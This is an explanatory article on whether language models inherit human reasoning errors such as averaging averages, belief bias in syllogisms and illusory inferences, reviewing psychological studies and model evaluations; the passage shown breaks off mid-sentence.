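# Whether language models inherit human methodological errors along with human reasoning methods

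## What is an error of method, and how does it differ from a slip?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece that is likely to follow. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The models learn largely from human writing, including web pages, textbooks, research papers, and forum arguments. This writing contains human reasoning methods, and psychologists have catalogued the faults in those methods for half a century. People neglect base rates (how common something is before considering evidence about a particular case) and judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Trained researchers misread their own statistical tests.

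People also use language models to check human work. If the models picked up the faults along with the methods, they may miss the same mistakes that the people who did the work missed. Whether they do depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose one clinic cures 5 of its 10 patients and another cures 90 of its 100. Together they cure 95 of 110 patients, or 86%. Averaging the two clinics' rates, 50% and 90%, is a tempting way to find the overall rate, but it produces 70% because it gives the clinic with 10 patients as much weight as the clinic with 100.

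Now suppose someone else pools the patients, as they should, but adds 5 and 90 to get 85, and reports 85 out of 110, or 77%. This is an *error of application*, a slip in carrying out a sound rule. The 70% is an *error of method*, because the rule itself is wrong and gives a wrong answer even when followed correctly.

A checker who repeats every sum will reject the 77% but accept the 70%, because 50 and 90 do make 140 and half of 140 is 70. If the checker also thinks that averaging is the right way to combine two rates, extra care won't help, and neither will a second checker who thinks the same. To find the error, someone has to ask whether averaging fits the question.

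Bad rules can also go unnoticed for a long time. The correct figure is a weighted average, in which the small clinic counts for 10/110, or about 9%, but the simple average counts it for 50%. This 41-point difference in weight, multiplied by the 40-point difference between the cure rates, produces the 16-point error. If the clinics had been the same size, there would have been no error, so a person could average the averages of equal groups for years without getting a wrong answer.

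The psychologist James Reason drew this distinction for human error. His scheme, which *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* sets out, separates slips and lapses, where the plan would have worked but the person failed to carry it out, from mistakes, where the person chose the wrong goal or means. In *Exploring patterns of error in acute care using framework analysis*, some doctors forgot to remove the tourniquet after inserting a cannula, which is a slip. Others decided on tests such as a heart tracing before checking the patient's airway, which is a mistake because it follows a faulty rule about what comes first.

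The difference also appears in data on children's subtraction. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, drew on thousands of students' subtraction tests and called a faulty procedure a "bug". Someone who knows a child's bug can predict which problems the child will get wrong and even the digits of the wrong answers. Slips can't be predicted this way. Bugs are also common. Young and O'Shea, in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, took a correct set of subtraction rules and made simple changes, such as leaving one out. With these changes they could account for about two-thirds of ten-year-olds' errors, after setting aside misremembered number facts.

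Averaging the averages is a bug of this sort, and adults have it. In *Concept or Computation*, Pollatsek, Lima and Well (1981) gave 37 undergraduates a version of the clinic problem. A student earns a grade-point average of 3.2 over two semesters at one college and 3.8 over three semesters at another; what is the overall average? Only 14 gave the right answer, 3.56. The most common wrong answer was 3.5, the simple average. In separate interviews, 13 of 15 students gave 3.5 at some point. The interviewers then tried an extreme case, with one semester at the first college and seven at the second. Of the 12 students who heard it, three worked out the correct answer and seven stuck with 3.5. Such a strong hint would expose most slips, but it did little here because, in the researchers' view, many of these students had no other method.

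### What makes an answer wrong

Whether 70% is an error in the clinic example depends on the question. It is the wrong answer to what share of patients recovered. If a health official had asked how well the average clinic does, counting each clinic once, 70% would be right and 86% would be wrong. Calling an answer an error therefore requires a *normative answer*, the one that is correct for the question by the standard of logic, probability theory or another stated system.

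Nobody disputes the standard in the case of the clinics, but psychologists who study judgment do disagree about theirs. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* describes people as violating a norm "viewed by the experimenter as the rational one". That norm is usually Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far new evidence should move an earlier estimate. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded a tradition that treats departures from the rule as faults. A rival school, which *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* calls ecological rationality, regards many of the shortcuts behind them as sensible responses to limited computing power and to people's environments.

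Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from related findings. *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context* recounts that many took conservatism, the tendency to change one's beliefs too little in response to new evidence, as a sign that the mind follows Bayes' rule with some limitation, while many took base-rate neglect as a sign that it does not follow the rule at all.

Tests of language models can likewise score a model against Bayes' rule or against people's answers, and the two scores can differ. A model that answers 86% is right, but its answer differs from that of most of those undergraduates. Some experiments deliberately leave the right answer partly open. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) used causal puzzles with missing details to see what assumptions people and models would make. When a model and people answer such a puzzle differently, neither has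 necessarily made an error.

### How a language model is made

Developers train a model in stages, and human reasoning can get in at every one of them, though in different forms.

*Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage. The model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next token, a word or part of a word. Most leading companies say little about what the text contains, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes everything. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, encyclopaedia articles and academic PDFs. The team collected 238 million PDFs and kept 108 million after filtering. A collection of that size must include papers with bad statistics as well as good. The model learns to predict the next token in both, and nothing in that task marks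 a bad method as bad. However, the training text also includes textbooks that warn against the bad method.

Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage, midtraining, on 100 billion tokens that the team chose to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning. The team labels more than 57% of this material synthetic. Some of it is reasoning written out by other models, including Google's Gemini, and other synthetic sets rework text from Reddit and Wikipedia. Olmo 3 therefore learns human reasoning partly through text that other models produced, and a fault in the material could come from a person or a machine. Commercial developers also mix their sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models.

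A model that has only been pretrained tends to treat a request as text to continue. *Instruction tuning* changes this by training the model on example requests with answers. If an example answer averages the averages of different-sized groups without weighting them by size, the model learns from that answer as readily as from a correct one.

Training by reward often comes next, and one version of it relies on human opinion. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how annotators compare answers and choose the more helpful or accurate one, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Human reasoning enters at this stage through the annotators' judgments. If they find the 70% answer convincing, training will favour it, even if none of them would have written it.

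Reward can also come from a program that checks final answers. Developers use this heavily for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trained a model called R1-Zero this way, with no human-written worked solutions at the reward stage, partly on the ground that such solutions introduce "cognitive biases". The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt then received a number, its advantage, which determined how strongly training would push towards it or away from it:

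advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In this scheme, the clinic question would give a reward of 1 for answering 86% and 0 for anything else. If 4 of the 16 attempts pool the patients, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The pooling attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the rest about −0.6, so the model shifts towards pooling. But if all 16 attempts average the averages, every reward is 0, no attempt gets an advantage, and the model learns nothing about pooling from the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the general point that reward training "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

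The technique clearly works. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But it removes human faults only in part. R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on human text, and the starting model matters a lot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which one reward recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models, which lacked the habit of correcting themselves. Rewarding final answers also doesn't correct a bad rule when it happens to give the right result, as averaging does when clinics are the same size. Somebody also has to supply the answer key, and if it mistakenly listed 70%, the same training would teach the model not to pool.

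DeepSeek brought back examples of human-style thinking and preference-based rewards when it trained the full R1 model, partly because the output of the earlier R1-Zero was hard to read.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Human errors can get into a model in many ways. It takes separate evidence to show that a particular error got in by one of them, and different evidence again to show that the error makes the model less reliable as a checker.

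To show that models make human-like errors, researchers need to give people and models the same problems and compare which wrong answers they give, as well as how many. A model that answers 77% to the clinic question is wrong, but it hasn't made the same mistake as the undergraduates. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* makes the right type of comparison, testing more than 20 models against a human baseline on the same causal problems.

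Language models' errors may not resemble human ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) cites earlier work in which many of the models' wrong answers were unlike human ones, such as sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer. When its researchers repeated classic tests on the latest commercial models, they no longer found the errors that earlier studies had reported. The models may reason better, or they may have learned the solutions to these famous tests, which are all over the internet. The second possibility is a reason to use new problems.

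The claim of *inheritance* is that a model makes an error because it learned from human text or human feedback. Writers often slide from claiming resemblance to claiming inheritance. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) says that models have "indeed acquired the many biases of the species that created them". This has decent support for social stereotypes, since word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words computed from large bodies of text, reproduced human associations years earlier. For reasoning, though, the support is that models show the human biases on classic tasks, which is evidence only of resemblance. *CogBias* (2026) says more carefully that models "may acquire" the shortcuts in human writing.

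A language model that neglects base rates as people do may have copied the error from human writing, but the problem could also mislead learners that have no one to copy. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (Kharratzadeh and Shultz, 2015) describes a neural network that learned probabilities from how often events occurred, without any human writing to imitate, and uses it to offer a new explanation of base-rate neglect.

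*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) tries to explain why people sometimes give too little weight to the base rate and sometimes too little to the evidence. Its explanation is that a system of limited capacity that learns to approximate Bayes' rule has to devote that capacity to the situations it meets often. Gershman, a co-author, restates this idea in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022). People who practised on problems where the base rate was uninformative learned to ignore it, and then made errors on problems where it was informative. The same account explains belief bias, the habit of judging an inference by how believable its content is. A language model is also a learner of limited capacity, so it could plausibly arrive at these shortcuts without copying them from people.

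Some cases are less clear, because a learner may draw a wrong rule from correct examples. Brown and VanLehn repeat a suggestion that children who borrow in every column of a subtraction may have seen only examples in which borrowing was necessary. A model could likewise learn an error from human text that doesn't contain it, and deleting bad reasoning from the training data wouldn't prevent that.

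*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists three sources of bias in models: the pretraining text, feedback from biased human raters, and the architecture, which can make a model sensitive to the order of information regardless of its training data. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the text or the feedback, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the bias changes. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) is a case study of where models' biases originate.

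A *model auditor* is a language model used to find mistakes in reasoning or research. It may have *shared blindness*, which means that it misses the same errors as the people it checks more often than its overall miss rate would predict. To test for this, researchers need to show people and models the same flawed work and count the flaws that both miss. Suppose people miss 40% of the flaws and the model misses 30%. If the misses were unrelated, both would miss the same flaw about 12% of the time. If that happens 25% of the time instead, the misses are related, though perhaps only because some flaws are hard for anyone to spot.

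The "therefore" is the weak point because a model might average the averages when asked for a cure rate, yet flag the same step in a spreadsheet, having also learned from textbooks that warn against it. An auditor could also miss the same errors as people without having inherited that tendency, if the problem misleads any learner of limited capacity. The clinic gets the wrong figure either way, but better training text would help only if the text caused the error.

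## Do models call an argument valid because they believe its conclusion?

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion (if a premise is false) and an invalid argument can have a true one. Researchers usually test people's grasp of this with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises about three categories lead to a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two invalid examples:

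- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects.

The arguments about roses and mice have the same form: all A are B, all C are B, therefore all C are A. The premises leave open whether A and C overlap. This flaw is obvious in the argument about mice, because both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument about roses has the same flaw, but its conclusion happens to be true.

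Someone who accepts the argument about roses and rejects the one about mice has probably judged the conclusions instead of the arguments. This is belief bias, which researchers also call a *content effect* because the subject matter changes a judgment that should depend on form alone. It is an error of method because a person can apply the rule "valid if the conclusion is true" correctly and still wrongly accept the argument about roses. People keep using the rule for much the same reason they keep averaging averages. It often gives the right answer, because good arguments often have true conclusions.

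### Students and cigarettes

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates four short passages on current affairs and asked whether a stated conclusion followed from each. In one case the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which nearly everyone believes. (The premises would still hold in a world where the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes.)

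Across this topic and three others, 46% of the students accepted valid arguments whose conclusions were hard to believe, while 92% accepted invalid arguments whose conclusions were easy to believe. They did well when belief and logic agreed, with 92% accepting the valid arguments and only 8% accepting the invalid ones.

Validity affected the students' answers only when the conclusion was hard to believe. They accepted such conclusions far more often if they followed from the passage. The researchers repeated the experiment with 64 students and then with 32, and in the last version they told the students twice to say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Even then, 67% accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 6% for unbelievable ones.

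Evans and colleagues offered more than one explanation. People may check an argument only if they doubt its conclusion, and otherwise accept it. Or they may check every argument but misunderstand what "follows" means, and so accept a believable conclusion that the premises allow but don't guarantee. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, a later meta-analysis, lists both explanations among several competing theories.

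### The same test for language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared people with language models in a preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), and a journal article, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). They mainly tested models that are now old (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5), but they wrote new problems that were unlikely to be in the training data and gave the same problems to people. In the main sample, 625 people each answered one question from each of three tasks.

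The easiest task was to complete a comparison, such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are...". The logical answer is "bigger than seas", even though that is plainly false. Nearly all the people and models got this task right, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy for either group. The models were less confident, though, when the right answer contradicted the facts.

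The syllogism task used twelve groups of arguments. Each group combined three subjects, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, into valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. People and all five models were more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid whenever its conclusion was believable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 relied more on content than on logic. The models also tended to fail on the same individual problems as people, even after the researchers controlled for problem type.

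The hardest task was a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you must turn over D and 7, since only a D paired with something other than 3 would break it. Most people pick D and 3. They usually do better when the rule is familiar, such as that children who are playing games must have finished their homework. In that version, the cards to turn over are those for the child who is playing games and the child whose homework isn't done.

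People did no better than chance on these puzzles overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only when the rule was realistic. Another 360 people did no better, even though the researchers offered them a bonus for a correct answer. The models generally beat the people and showed a larger content effect. When they made mistakes, people tended to choose the two cards mentioned in the rule, while models more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. This difference is less certain, because the models' errors sometimes looked more human when the researchers scored the answers another way.

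The effect of content on accuracy therefore grew with difficulty, from almost nothing on comparisons to a substantial gap on syllogisms and cards. This was partly because everyone got nearly every comparison right, which left content little room to lower the score. The models were less confident on absurd comparisons, which suggests that content was already having some influence there.

### What happens inside the model

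Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in ten openly available models from the Qwen and Gemma families and then looked for its mechanism. They built 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 possible pairs of premise types, and scored each model with this formula:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid arguments with believable conclusions − accuracy on valid arguments with unbelievable ones) + (accuracy on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions − accuracy on invalid arguments with believable ones)]

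A score of 0 means believability makes no difference on average, and a score of 1 means it determines every verdict. Applying the formula to the 1983 students' results gives only a rough comparison, because the syllogisms were different. The table shows the percentage of arguments that each group or model called valid.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
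|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, 24 students | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 | 0.65 |
| 64 students | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 | 0.39 |
| 32 students | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 100 | 61 | 33 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 | 0.10 |

The ten models showed content effects of 0.06 to 0.42 when they had to answer in one word, and of about 0 to 0.15 when they wrote out their reasoning first.

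Belief distorted the students' verdicts most on invalid arguments, and their typical error was to accept a bad argument for something they believed. In nine of the ten models answering directly, belief had a larger effect on valid arguments, and in the tenth the two effects were equal. These models' typical error was to reject a good argument for something false. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, recognised every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 29% of those with an unbelievable one, while it wrongly accepted just 19% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. An auditor with this bias would raise false alarms more often than it would miss flaws. Most of the older models in the DeepMind study had leaned towards the human pattern, so the resemblance between people and models varies with the model and the test.

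To find the mechanism, the researchers recorded each model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next, just before the model gave its verdict. They averaged the activations over all the arguments the model called valid, then subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that runs from "invalid" to "valid". In a separate task, the models judged whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true. The same subtraction gave a direction from "false" to "true", which the researchers treated as representing plausibility.

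They tested whether these directions affected the model's verdicts by adding or subtracting them as the model ran, a technique known as *steering*. If the model was about to answer "invalid", they added the validity direction, and if it was about to answer "valid", they subtracted it. This had almost no effect in early layers but reversed nearly every verdict in late layers.

The two directions were close together. Their cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was between 0.48 and 0.64 for the two main models. The researchers also compared validity with two unrelated judgments, whether a request is harmless and whether one category is broader than another. Those similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so the overlap doesn't arise simply because all the tasks ask for a one-word answer.

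In the main test, the researchers steered each model with the plausibility direction while it judged validity. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where steering across the two tasks reversed more than three-quarters of the answers. In the remaining model, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half. The validity direction also changed the models' judgments of whether statements were true.

This is good evidence that the models use overlapping signals for "this follows" and "this is true". It is weaker evidence that the overlap causes the bias models ordinarily show, since adding one of two similar directions also adds some of the other. Models with more similar directions did tend to have larger content effects, and an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the effect. But reasoning before answering greatly reduced the bias while leaving the directions about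 equally similar, so it seems to reduce the overlap's effect without removing the overlap.

The researchers also tried to correct the bias by pushing the model towards whatever is special to judging validity. They took its average activation while it judged validity, subtracted its average activation while it judged truth, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at one layer. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, the content effect dropped from 0.35 to 0.07, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model must have lost roughly as much accuracy on the problems where belief helps as it gained on those where belief misleads.

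Qwen3-14B appears to have done better, with accuracy rising from 86.5% to 96.7% and the content effect falling from 0.21 to 0.04. However, the main results also list 96.7% as the same model's accuracy when it reasons first, so the figure may be a copying error. The researchers also chose the layer that gave the best result, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They suspect the two signals overlap because of the training text, but did not test that.

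### How large the effect is now

The size of the effect now depends mostly on how capable the model is and whether it reasons before answering. On short syllogisms, the effect has almost disappeared in the strongest models tested, but small models still show a lot of it.

Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and compared accuracy where logic and belief agreed with accuracy where they conflicted. Twelve models did better when the two agreed. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 points for the top models and reached 46.9 for the worst. The gap is a slightly imperfect measure of belief bias because the researchers counted conclusions made of nonsense words, such as "glorps", as unbelievable. A model that calls arguments invalid when they contain strange words would look biased by belief even if its beliefs had no effect on its answers.

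OpenAI's GPT-5 makes very few mistakes of this kind. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), it correctly judged 255 of 256 classic syllogisms written in ordinary words, and it got all 256 right only when long random symbols replaced the words. A single miss is too little evidence that content affected its verdicts. Its explanations were less reliable, and it gave a wrong one for 16 of the 255 syllogisms it judged correctly.

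Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested consistency differently, using a point on which logicians have disagreed. Traditional logic assumes that the things under discussion exist, so "All unicorns are hairy animals" implies that some unicorns are hairy. The implication doesn't hold in modern logic, which makes no such assumption. The traditional standard accepts 24 forms of syllogism as valid, and the modern standard accepts 15 of those.

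GPT-5 applied the modern standard every time, in English and Chinese, whether or not the things in the argument existed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answering in English, matched the modern standard on 99% of one set of problems but 64% of another, and the sets differed in whether the subject existed. Either standard is defensible, but a model that switches between them depending on the subject matter isn't judging by form alone.

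In the same experiment, training a model to reason at length had a large effect. Without that training, the small model Qwen3-8B matched the modern standard on 65% to 70% of the English problems, barely above the 62.5% it would have scored by calling every argument valid. The version with the training scored 97% to 98%. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step produced only part of the increase.

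Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning helps some models much more than others. They multiplied each model's accuracy by one minus its belief gap, so that a perfect, unbiased model would score 100. Reasoning first raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 51 to 82 but Mistral-7B only from 30 to 34, so a written explanation can still have the same bias as a quick answer.

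Their own remedy was another form of steering. They trained a small network to predict what a model's activations would be if the argument used letters instead of real things ("All X need Y" instead of "All flowers need water"), then nudged the model towards the predicted activations. Average scores over six models rose from 58 to 97 in English, but only from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, although the syllogisms had the same forms. The network was trained only on English examples, and part of what it learned was evidently specific to English.

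SemEval, a series of contests for language-processing systems, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to content effects. Teams' systems judged syllogisms in up to twelve languages, and the scoring rewarded accuracy and penalised bias. In one training example, put here in simpler words, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that all canines are mammals. The argument is invalid, although its conclusion is true.

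Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored perfectly on the basic English task. Their system extracted the form of each argument, partly with a language model, and looked it up in a table of the 24 traditionally valid forms. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, similarly used a formal logic program for part of the task. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had a small Qwen model decide whether each argument was valid, but trained it on syllogisms with placeholders instead of real things. It reached 96.3% accuracy.

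These systems succeed by removing the content, so their scores are a poor guide to how biased an unaided model is. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a high content effect in a small model, Qwen 3 4B, working without a logic program. It also warns that the contest's ranking formula, applied to a small test set, could heavily penalise accurate systems with little bias. A look-up table works only because syllogisms come in so few forms, and nobody has a table of all the valid ways to get from data to a conclusion in a research paper.

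In tasks closer to real work, models also favour what they already believe. In *DERELAB* (2026), they had to revise a belief when new information conflicted with it. Of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, 17 showed a significant bias towards the earlier belief. The researchers turned on extended thinking for only one model, Qwen3-32B, and it suppressed the bias. A model can therefore do very well on syllogisms and still give its prior beliefs too much weight elsewhere.

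### When belief is a sensible guide

Outside a logic test, people usually want to know whether to believe an argument's conclusion, not just whether the argument is valid, and what they already know is relevant to that. Lampinen and colleagues point out that using an argument's content may help people reason quickly and accurately in familiar situations, and may help a model predict text, most of which is believable. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues argue in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* that theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic don't need to set logic against belief.

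Judging an argument by its conclusion is partly good logic. If an argument has true premises and a false conclusion, it must be invalid. Anyone who knows that insects and mice all need oxygen, and that mice aren't insects, can reject the argument about mice without thinking about its form. If the premises are in doubt, a false conclusion still shows that either a premise is false or the argument is invalid. But a true conclusion doesn't show that an argument is valid, because invalid arguments can also have true conclusions.

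Using a belief to judge an argument becomes a serious problem when people then use the argument to strengthen the belief. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely, or odds of 4 to 1, and then reads a worthless argument for it. The reader should stay at 80%. But if the reader decides that the argument must be sound because the claim is plausible, and treats a sound argument of this sort as evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, the reader counts the same belief twice and ends up with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%.

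An auditor who works this way is not much use, because the person who asked for the audit wanted to know whether the evidence supports the claim, and could have judged the claim's plausibility without help. People seem to review research like this. Evans and colleagues compared their result with a study by Lord, Lepper and Ross, who found that people accepted research at face value when it agreed with their views and criticised its methods when it didn't. A busy reader can defend this as a way to ration effort, since surprising results are more likely to be wrong. But that leaves someone else to find the bad methods behind unsurprising results, and a model auditor that does the same will miss them.

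## Do models fall for the logical illusions that people fall for?

Some arguments fool people who have no opinion about the conclusion. Here is one about a card game:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

*Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites unpublished data in which 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace.

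The correct answer is no. Suppose John has a queen, Ahmed has a jack, Sally has a king and nobody has an ace. Both premises are then true, but Mary has no ace. Reading "or else" as "one or the other but not both" makes no difference, because only the half about John is true in this case.

Psychologists call this mistake an *illusory inference*. Belief bias can't explain it, since nobody has a prior view about Mary's cards. So many people draw the same wrong conclusion that it looks like an error of method, and there is a theory of what that method is.

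### Premises as questions

Koralus and Mascarenhas (2013), in *The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning*, proposed that people treat premises as questions and answers ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). On this account, someone facing the card problem goes through three steps:

1. The premise with "or else" raises a question. Is this the situation where Mary has an ace and someone else has a king, or the one where John has a queen and someone else has a jack?
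2. The person takes "Sally has a king" as the answer. A king appears in the Mary situation but not in the John situation, so the person keeps the Mary situation and drops the other.
3. The person reads off whatever else is in the situation that remains, including Mary's ace.

The mistake is in step 2. The description of the John situation doesn't mention a king, but it doesn't rule one out. In the formal version of the theory, the reasoner counts how many elementary facts each alternative shares with the new information and keeps the alternative with the highest count, or all of the top alternatives if several tie.

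People can escape the illusion by asking another question first. Suppose that, before hearing about Sally, a person asks whether anyone has a king in the John situation. That situation then splits into a version with a king and a version without. The news about Sally now fits the Mary situation and the John-with-a-king situation equally well, so the person keeps both and can no longer conclude that Mary has an ace. Koralus and Mascarenhas proved that a reasoner who asks about every elementary statement in this way draws only valid conclusions, at least in arguments built from words like "and", "or" and "not".

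But that is a lot of work, because each yes-or-no question can double the number of situations. Four questions can produce 16, and Koralus and Mascarenhas say people can keep at most five to seven in mind.

Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, tested the theory on simpler card problems. In one problem, they told 120 people that there is an ace and a queen, or else a king and a ten, and then that there is a king. Across four such problems, 90% to 94% drew the invalid conclusion (here, that there is a ten). On similar problems without the trap, only 13% or 14% drew any invalid conclusion. Another 120 people saw the premises in reverse order, and 81% to 84% of them drew the invalid conclusion. The theory predicts a drop of this kind, because people can't easily treat a fact as the answer to a question that hasn't been raised yet.

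The illusion also occurs in problems without cards. In another experiment, people heard that every boy or every girl is coming to a party, and that John is coming. In about 82% of answers to problems like this, people accepted that Bill must be coming too.

### How correct examples could teach the fallacy

The same shortcut often gives the right answer. According to the theory, the premise "If there is an ace, there is a king" brings to mind a situation with an ace and a king, and another with no ace.

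Someone who then learns that there is an ace keeps the ace-and-king situation and validly concludes that there is a king. Almost everyone gets this right. Someone who instead learns that there is a king keeps the same situation and concludes that there is an ace, which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. *Review of Philipp Koralus' Reason and Inquiry* (Hoek, 2023) explains this fallacy in the same way as the illusory inference. The reasoning is the same in both cases, but only the first conclusion is valid, because an ace contradicts the discarded "no ace" situation and a king doesn't.

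In everyday life, the alternatives people mention often exclude each other. If an airline announces that a flight will either leave on time from gate 5 or leave late from gate 9, a traveller who hears that it is late can go straight to gate 9.

Two different rules therefore fit the successful examples:

- Keep the situation that the new fact mentions.
- Discard the situations that the new fact contradicts.

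Only the rule about contradiction is sound, but a learner who sees only examples where the rules give the same answer can't tell which rule is right. Children who borrow in every column of a subtraction have a similar problem.

In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) applied this argument to language models. If the theory is right, a model that learns to imitate ordinary human reasoning should pick up the fallacies too, even if its training text contains far more correct reasoning than incorrect reasoning. One possible remedy is to add problems on which the two rules disagree, with correct solutions, to the training text. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica suggest generating such problems by computer.

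The argument explains how a model could acquire the fallacies, not whether any model did.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave three generations of OpenAI's models 61 problems in logic, probability and decision-making, including Wason's card puzzle. Most of the problems came from a book on the theory. The researchers asked each problem in two ways. In the first, the model had to say what, if anything, followed from the premises. In the second, it had to say whether a particular conclusion followed, the one the theory predicts people will draw.

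| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct answer | 56% | 48% | 64% |
| Gave a human-like fallacy | 18% | 33% | 34% |
| Accepted a human-like fallacy when asked about it | 18% | 23% | 20% |

Across the 61 problems, the number of fallacies rose from 11 (18%) for GPT-3 to 21 (34%) for GPT-4. Nearly all of the increase came between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 committed one more fallacy than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also gave more correct answers than GPT-3, so the additional fallacies must have replaced other kinds of mistake. The figures imply that fallacies made up about 41% of GPT-3's wrong answers and about 95% of GPT-4's.

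GPT-4's explanations were sometimes much as the theory would suggest. In one problem, the first premise was that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or else Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. The second was that Jane is kneeling by the fire. GPT-4 answered that the first part of the either-or statement was therefore true, and that Jane was looking at the TV.

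The increase was much less clear when the models only had to judge a conclusion. GPT-4 accepted 12 fallacies and GPT-3 accepted 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is arguably the more relevant result for auditing, because an auditor mostly judges conclusions that other people have drawn.

Koralus and Wang-Maścianica also tried to prevent the fallacies by telling the models to turn each premise into a question and keep track of the alternatives. This stopped 14 of 17 fallacies in GPT-3.5, compared with 4 of 17 for a plain instruction to reason step by step. In GPT-4 it did no better than the plain instruction, stopping 7 of 19 fallacies to the plain instruction's 8. If too little questioning caused GPT-4's mistakes, the special instruction should have stopped more of them than the plain one did.

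### A test on 38 models

Richardson and colleagues, including Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, then ran a much larger test. They published the final version at a machine-learning conference as *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2026).

Famous puzzles may be in a model's training data, so the team generated new ones with PyETR, a program that calculates what the theory predicts. The generator started from a few basic argument forms and altered them at random, for instance by adding a "not" or an extra alternative. It kept adding premises until a problem contained 4 to 11 elementary statements and the theory predicted an invalid conclusion. The team then dressed up the 383 resulting problems in 12 imaginary settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory. One problem, put more briefly here, had these premises:

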